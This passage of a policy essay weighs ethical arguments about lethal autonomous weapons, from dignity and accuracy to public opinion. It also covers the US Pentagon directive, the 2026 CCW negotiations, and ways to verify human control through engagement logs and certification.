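Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, and Christof Heyns, who was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, would object to the drone even if courts could always find someone to blame. They argue that anyone who takes a life must be able to weigh what it is worth and decide against taking it, and that a machine can do neither. Asaro connects this to due process because he thinks only a person can make the judgement that keeps a killing from being arbitrary. Heyns stressed that a machine reduces the person facing it to a target, who cannot appeal to anyone's humanity. On this view, the wrong is the same even if the weapon never makes a mistake, and soldiers who are lawful targets suffer it too.

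Seumas Miller argues that because a computer cannot recognise innocence or mercy, its programmers have to give it physical substitutes. One of his examples is a rule to shoot only at two-legged, weapon-carrying figures in light blue uniforms with no other figures close by. A soldier following a similar order could still notice that one of the figures was a terrified teenager trying to surrender.

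In a later article, *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow makes the related argument that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for the enemy or even convey disrespect. A reply in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that accepted weapons are no different. An artillery crew may fire at a position miles away without seeing anyone there, and the shell will still hit a soldier who raises his hands while it is in the air. An F-16 pilot bombing through thick cloud gives the people below no more individual attention. If these attacks can be permissible, a lack of consideration in the final moments cannot be enough to make an attack wrong.

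Critics of the dignity argument also compare autonomous weapons to mines, but this comparison helps them less, because someone can consistently oppose both. Sparrow condemned anti-personnel mines in 2007 partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill, and many states have banned these mines.

Artillery is the harder case. Supporters of Asaro and Heyns can answer that a person at least decided to shell that position because of the soldiers in it. That distinction is fair, but it depends on whether anyone judged the particular attack, not on whether a machine carried out the last step. An autonomous weapon confined to a known enemy position for ten minutes would therefore fall in the same category as the artillery.

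Human decisions are not always respectful, either. A soldier who kills prisoners out of hatred has made a fully human decision, and it is hard to see how it respects the people he kills. The dignity argument is most convincing against weapons that search for people and select them by their appearance or behaviour, which the ICRC would ban anyway. It is much less convincing against a drone that attacks radars. The drone killed the fishing crew without any decision being made about them as people, and it is difficult to say whether that makes their deaths worse than if a human crew had killed them by an honest mistake.

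### A duty to use the more accurate weapon

The roboticist Ronald Arkin takes nearly the opposite view. As Simpson and Müller summarise it, he thinks using robots is justified if fewer people would die than in fighting between humans. Cummings goes further and says commanders would be obliged to use a weapon that had proved better than people. She thinks commanders would owe this to soldiers as well as civilians because, she says, nobody who kills someone by accident ever truly recovers.

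This duty also has a legal version. Matthew Miller explains that if two weapons would achieve the same military advantage, the rule on precautions requires the commander to choose the one that puts civilians at less risk. The law might therefore require the commander to choose an exceptionally reliable autonomous weapon. But the rule applies only to weapons that are available and suitable, and it does not require anyone to carry out the attack.

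A lower death toll may not be enough, as Simpson and Müller show with an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Suppose each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying from some hazard, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. This leaves only 11 expected deaths, 1 in the large group and 10 in the small one. Yet people in the small group are five times as likely to die as before, and they can reasonably object to being put at greater risk to make others safer.

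Simpson and Müller therefore require that robots put the enemy's non-combatants at less risk than an all-human force would, and that this risk be as low as is technologically feasible. They accept that the soldiers who stay at home gain even more, because the non-combatants gain too.

A weapon could halve civilian deaths overall and still fail these conditions. If it often mistook tractors for armoured vehicles, farmers would be in more danger than before. Lenman's example suggests that this would be wrong, which is another reason to certify weapons for particular places rather than on their average performance. The requirement to reduce risk as far as possible also creates a problem for Cummings. If a certified weapon makes fewer mistakes when a person checks its targets, the duty to use the better option would require that person. Her argument supports removing people only where they add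 nothing or make things worse, as they may in defence against incoming missiles.

### Easier strikes and more of them

The argument for a duty to use the more accurate weapon assumes that the attack would happen anyway. Sparrow noted in 2007 that militaries wanted uncrewed aircraft because they were cheaper and put no pilots at risk. Both advantages make it easier to order an attack. Cummings acknowledges that better weapons might make leaders less inclined towards diplomacy.

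Suppose human crews carry out 100 strikes and get 5 per cent wrong, for 5 wrongful strikes. An autonomous weapon gets only 2 per cent wrong, but because it is cheap and safe to use, the military carries out 400 strikes, 8 of them wrongful. At these error rates, civilians are better off only if the military carries out fewer than two and a half times as many strikes as it would with human crews. Accurate strikes also kill people, and soldiers' deaths matter even when they are lawful.

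More strikes are not always worse. A country defending itself against an invasion may have good reason to attack more often, and a strike that ends a siege early could save many civilians. Piloted drones and cruise missiles already spare the attacker's crews, so autonomy would add to an existing effect, though it is unknown by how much. Sparrow also expected competition to push states toward autonomy, since a military that required human approval for its strikes would be at a disadvantage against one that did not.

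Design certification measures how well a weapon performs in each attack, so it cannot deal with an increase in the number of attacks. The officials who approve targets could limit the number of strikes, but they work for the government that wants to carry them out. Anyone who defends a certified weapon because it saves lives should therefore also count the attacks that would not have happened without it.

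### What the public thinks

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the best recent survey. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 people online, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7. Three uses were non-lethal, such as finding supply routes in satellite images, and three were lethal. The uses also differed in how much they left to the AI.

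In every country, people preferred the non-lethal uses and gave the lowest rating to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. But they did not overwhelmingly reject it. The average rating was below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.)

People's general view of AI predicted their answers best. Each extra point of belief that AI benefits society went with 0.45 points more support for military AI overall, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of hawkishness. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to overall support. It predicted lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system, but belief in AI's benefits was about four times as strong a predictor. To the researchers' surprise, people who saw greater risks in AI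 were slightly more supportive of military AI. Some may have wanted it because they feared that rivals would build it.

The survey is good evidence that people distinguish between uses of AI and are most uneasy when it kills without supervision. It is weaker evidence about the weapons in this debate. The question described an AI-controlled "defense system", which probably sounds more acceptable than a drone sent to hunt for targets. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met stronger moral opposition. They also did not ask whether people would change their minds if the system made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

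Even a perfect survey question would not settle whether using such a weapon is right, because a majority can approve of something that wrongs a minority. The people most likely to be killed have a special claim to be heard, but the survey did not cover Ukraine or any other active war zone. Support for these weapons also rises with enthusiasm for everyday AI, so it may reflect a good experience with a chatbot more than a considered view about killing.

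## Which rule states could agree on and check

A rule on autonomous weapons will protect civilians only if governments adopt it and somebody can tell whether they obey it. The Pentagon's directive already binds the American military. At the UN, the GGE adopted a set of "elements" in September 2026 that could become a treaty, although states have not agreed to make them one. The directive and the elements both combine ideas from the opposing camps.

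### The American directive

Under Directive 3000.09, engineers must design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require anyone to approve each attack. The appropriate level may be high for a drone over a town and very low for a ship's missile defence. As Deveraux complained, the Pentagon has not explained how to determine which level is appropriate.

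Much of the rest of the Department of Defense's policy, including the realistic tests and the two rounds of senior approval, resembles certification. But the department checks whether a weapon works as its commanders intend, not whether it makes fewer mistakes than people would. The officials who approve the weapon also work for the department that wants to use it.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. If officials decide that a swarm sent after one tank formation is attacking a "specific target group", the swarm counts as semi-autonomous and is therefore exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, summarises a provision requiring the defense secretary to tell the congressional defense committees about any waiver within 30 days. The notice must give the reasons, describe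 the weapon and state how long the waiver will last, but part of it may be classified.

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 also requires the directive to be updated by 3 September and reviewed every year after that. CSIS notes that the policy has never had a fixed revision cycle before. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a rapid update if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Just Security argued in July that the update should tighten the definitions without overhauling them.

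Annual reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology. They also make the directive less useful as a promise to other countries, because each administration can rewrite it without anyone else's approval.

### The draft of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. States should ensure it through measures that include the following:

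- A person assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- Users limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a person, including by learning in real time.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

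Other parts of the draft are closer to certification. Under these, states should conduct legal reviews, check that significant modifications comply with IHL, and test weapons, including in realistic simulations. They should also train the people who use the weapons and take measures against biased data and automation bias. The draft also reflects the third camp's position in a clause calling for human judgement and control "across the lifecycle".

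The draft does not require a person to approve each attack or a weapon to outperform people, so it matches neither Article 36's rule nor Cummings's.

The draft leaves so much open that the nine-hour patrol over the fishing port could satisfy most of its list. A radar is a military object, and the commander can limit the patrol to a box on the map, nine hours and three engagements. If the munition has no data link, nobody can call it off, but the draft's "and/or" seems to allow a self-destruct timer instead of an off switch.

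The main obstacle would be a separate clause that prohibits using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. The commander would say that nobody could have foreseen the enemy moving a radar next to a school, and critics would answer that this is exactly what enemies do. The draft doesn't specify a number of hours or square miles that would settle the argument.

In 2025, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had asked delegations whether people could sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). Such indirect control is close to what Cummings had proposed.

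### What changed before adoption

The chair circulated a revised text in June 2026, a draft report in July and further suggestions on 11 August. Delegations then had a final week of meetings, about 30 hours in total. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial automatic transcript, shows what different delegations wanted. The group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September.

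| Subject | December 2025 | The final stage, August and September 2026 | Who wanted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" | Israel had objected to the old phrase, and the UK supported the new one |
| Law that applies | "International law, in particular IHL" | "International law applicable in armed conflict" | The United States proposed similar wording, which Canada welcomed and the UK could accept |
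| Making, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain" | Deleted | Delegations that the chair did not name rejected "shall" |
| Number of engagements | One of the limits | Missing from the August suggestions | Not named; Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC wanted it back |
| Knowledge of the weapon | Its capabilities, limitations and effects "are understood" | Its use and effects "can be understood" | The chair, who said understanding is hard to ensure |
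| Legal reviews | States "should" conduct them | States "must", which Türkiye reads as covering only each state's existing obligations | Some delegations were concerned that national obligations differ |

Delegations fought over the seemingly small change to the central phrase. In the United Nations transcript, Israel said that "human judgment and control", read as one idea, suggests that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Israel wanted to allow for judgment exercised through design, mission planning and the decision to activate. The UK argued that human mechanisms are only one kind of control, and that focusing on a single point in a weapon's life would leave out other important points.

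Canada, Greece and Panama preferred the old word order but said they could accept the new one, Canada with conditions. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement from the last day of the talks, recommended attaching "human" to both nouns. In the new order, "human" applies only to "judgment", so a state could argue that a software limit on the search area counts as control. The August suggestions also allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", which answers yes to the chair's 2025 question. Bangladesh warned that human involvement must not become "merely remote or procedural".

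Some delegations had wanted a stricter rule, and one proposal would have required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". Singapore replied that this seemed to imply constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible for air defences that have only seconds to react.

The ICRC told the meeting that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. This fits the ICRC's view that a commander may make the judgement at activation, and makes it harder for campaigners to argue that existing law already requires an operator at the controls.

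Delegations also disagreed about whether the listed measures were compulsory. The ICRC called them a minimum that states could not treat as optional, and pointed out that two of the August measures already required only that a user *can* do the things listed. It also noted that the text set no threshold for some things, such as the size of the area. Bangladesh objected to phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" because they risked turning safeguards into options. Canada said it did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations. A state that takes Canada's view could presumably adopt some and leave out others.

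The clearest loss was the deleted paragraph on manufacture and transfer. The chair explained on 3 September that "shall" sounded like treaty language to some delegations, while "should" might weaken states' existing obligations, so he removed the paragraph and left the matter to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted this, and Armenia wanted the text to cover the risk of buyers diverting weapons to others. Outsiders have the best chance of noticing a problem when weapons are sold, because sales involve contracts, shipments and at least two governments, and the elements now cover that stage less fully.

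Although some changes weakened the text, the chair's draft of 3 September kept the requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability that the July draft had added, and explained them more fully. The ICRC (2026) singled out these requirements for support, but some delegations said they were not agreed terms in IHL. In the debate on testing, another delegation asked to keep the reference to realistic simulations so that tests would reflect the unpredictability of combat (United Nations transcript). Supporters of certification should welcome all of this, but nobody proposed a minimum level of performance that a weapon must reach to pass.

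More changes came at the end. On 3 September the elements ran to at least paragraph 47. By the next evening the group's recommendations had moved up to paragraph 46, so at least two paragraphs had apparently been cut or merged. Austria later told a preparatory meeting that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had brought changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

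According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said hours before the adoption that the word "must" only reflects obligations a state already has. It said that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. Other states may read the same words differently, which is probably partly why they could all accept them.

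### Which weapons the report covers

The adopted characterization covers any combination of weapons and technology that can find, choose and attack a target by itself, with deadly results. It drops the December draft's requirement that the combination be "functionally integrated". Sari, in EJIL: Talk!, thinks the new wording could cover parts of a network, such as a sensor that might at some point supply data for an attack. States might then have to conduct a weapons review of equipment that nobody regards as a weapon. It is unclear whether they intended this.

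The report leaves out some attacks on a "specific group of targets". Shortly before the adoption, the chair recorded that this means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. If people specify only a category and the weapon determines which objects belong to it, the weapon is still a LAWS.

The chair's explanation of the characterization is one of the more useful results of the talks. Under it, a salvo fired at a known line of tanks seems to fall outside the characterization, while a drone looking for any radar of a given type falls within it. This distinction is very similar to the one between approving a target and approving a type of target. It does not settle the case where the formation scatters and the swarm finds lone tanks a mile away. A government could also dispute the explanation later, since it is not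 part of the characterization itself.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Most delegations agreed that the report was a compromise. Switzerland had called the draft of 3 September a minimum basis for moving forward. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the adopted text did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

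Seven countries that support a treaty (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the responsible committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) also reports that 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in a UN General Assembly committee on 29 October. General Assembly resolutions pass by a vote but do not bind states. The CCW decides by consensus, so one government can block a decision that all the others support.

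The talks ended early on Saturday 21 November with a weaker mandate. The 128 parties agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over two years. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the conference's president, Julien Thöni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". The GGE will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that states will decide only afterwards whether the result is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

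The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that IHL already governs these weapons. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia had also said that human control is important for complying with IHL, but that each state should decide its forms and methods. Critics of the phrase "human control" had feared this kind of version, which would not oblige Russia to change anything.

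Stop Killer Robots' campaign page *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the number of supporters midway through the conference. Jurist more cautiously describes the 98 as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. A government can be open to negotiations and still reject every strict clause. Even so, a clear majority of the CCW's parties wanted to go further than the conference did.

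If the next two years also end without a binding text, willing states could write a treaty elsewhere, as states did with anti-personnel mines. Its rules could be stricter because no state would have a veto. But the United States and Russia would probably stay out, and Russia has already called discussion in other forums counterproductive. The treaty would then mostly restrict countries that buy these weapons. Those countries might refuse to buy the weapons it prohibits, which could influence manufacturers.

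### The American and Chinese understanding

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

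An agreement between these two countries could matter more than a treaty that neither joins. But the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, and "involved" is a weaker word than anything in the GGE's drafts. It covers both the official who approved the software and the person who switches the drone on. Neither government could accuse the other of a breach without first explaining what it thought the two leaders had meant.

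### Checking whether a person was in control

Inspectors would find human control much harder to verify than the number of missile silos or the destruction of landmines, because the same weapon can operate with or without it. A Patriot launcher looks the same in automatic and semi-automatic mode. A software change could let a drone attack without the operator's approval it previously needed. Even if the drone's wreckage contained a radio, that would not show whether anyone had used it.

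Even a complete record of the approval would reveal little about its quality. An inspector could establish that an officer pressed a button at 14:03, but not whether the officer had looked at the pictures.

Engagement logs would help with part of the verification. For each attack, the weapon and its control station could record the sensor data, the software version, the limits the commander had set, what the operator's screen showed and how long the operator took. Militaries would not hand these records to a rival, but they could deposit a cryptographic hash of each log with a neutral body. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and it would not reveal anything about the attack. If a dispute arose, the military would show investigators that one log, and they would recompute the hash and compare it with the deposited one.

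Investigators could also inspect a random sample. If 1 attack in 20 had only a token review, and the log showed this, a sample of 60 logs would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such attack. Approvals given within 20 seconds, as sources reported from Gaza, would be immediately obvious.

The scheme has gaps. A matching hash proves that nobody changed the log after the hash was deposited, but not that the log was accurate. A military could fail to deposit hashes for some attacks, and outsiders would notice only if they could count the strikes independently. Officers who knew that inspectors checked the timing could leave the screen open for ten minutes without paying attention to it. A loitering munition with no data link also destroys most of its record when it hits the target, so the attacks with the least human involvement would leave the least evidence. The traceability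 requirement in the GGE's drafts could give states a reason to start keeping such logs, but the December draft does not oblige them to show the logs to anyone abroad.

### Checking a certificate

Certification should in principle be easier to check because tests produce data, but states have good reasons to keep that data secret. A list of the conditions in which a drone mistakes lorries for launchers would help buyers and civilians but also show an enemy how to disguise a launcher. Türkiye said in September that nothing in the GGE's report should require states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology.

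Weapons reviews are also hard for outsiders to check. Each government picks its own reviewers, usually lawyers and weapons specialists, and gives them the design, the test results and the intended use. Additional Protocol I does not prescribe a method or require a state to publish the review or disclose its outcome. One country may spend a year on a review and another may write a short memo, and outsiders would see no difference. The United States has not joined the Protocol but conducts legal reviews under its own policy. The December draft asks states to check modifications that have a "significant impact", but each state would decide for itself which modifications are significant.

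States could make certificates more credible without publishing everything by agreeing on the minimum number of trials, the range of weather, who plays the enemy, and which human crews to compare the weapon with. Brazil submitted a paper to the GGE in 2025 on using a standard from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, as a confidence-building measure, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. With an agreed standard, a government could publish a short certificate that named the standard, the permitted targets and the permitted places, and keep the details of failures secret. Allies who buy the same weapon might send observers to the trials. Rivals would still have to take the result on trust, and a fixed public test would tempt manufacturers to build weapons that pass it but do worse in other conditions.

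The December draft encourages states to share their legal review practices voluntarily, with allowance for national security and commercial secrets. This could be quite useful to countries that have never reviewed software that learns. Reviewers could compare the questions they ask, such as which features of an image the weapon relies on. But a good description of a government's review procedure does not show that the government followed it for a particular drone.

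For now, most checking would have to happen inside each country. The draft requires "internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents, but it does not provide for international inspectors. Members of Congress with access to classified papers can find out whether the Pentagon waived a review and whether the right officials signed, because these are fairly simple questions of fact. Deciding whether the level of human judgement had been "appropriate" would be much harder. Countries without an independent legislature would not have this check.

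Outsiders have a better chance of checking limits on targets and places. If a treaty allowed autonomous weapons to attack only ships, aircraft, tanks and military radars, and only away from civilians, then a burnt-out bus in a town would be evidence that something had gone wrong, whoever or whatever had picked the target. Satellite pictures, wreckage and witnesses could help establish what was hit and where. The attacker could still claim that a person had chosen the bus by mistake, and investigators would need the log to check that claim. But they would at least know which attacks to ask about, which they could not learn from the same evidence if the rule required only that people exercise judgement or that the weapon pass its tests.
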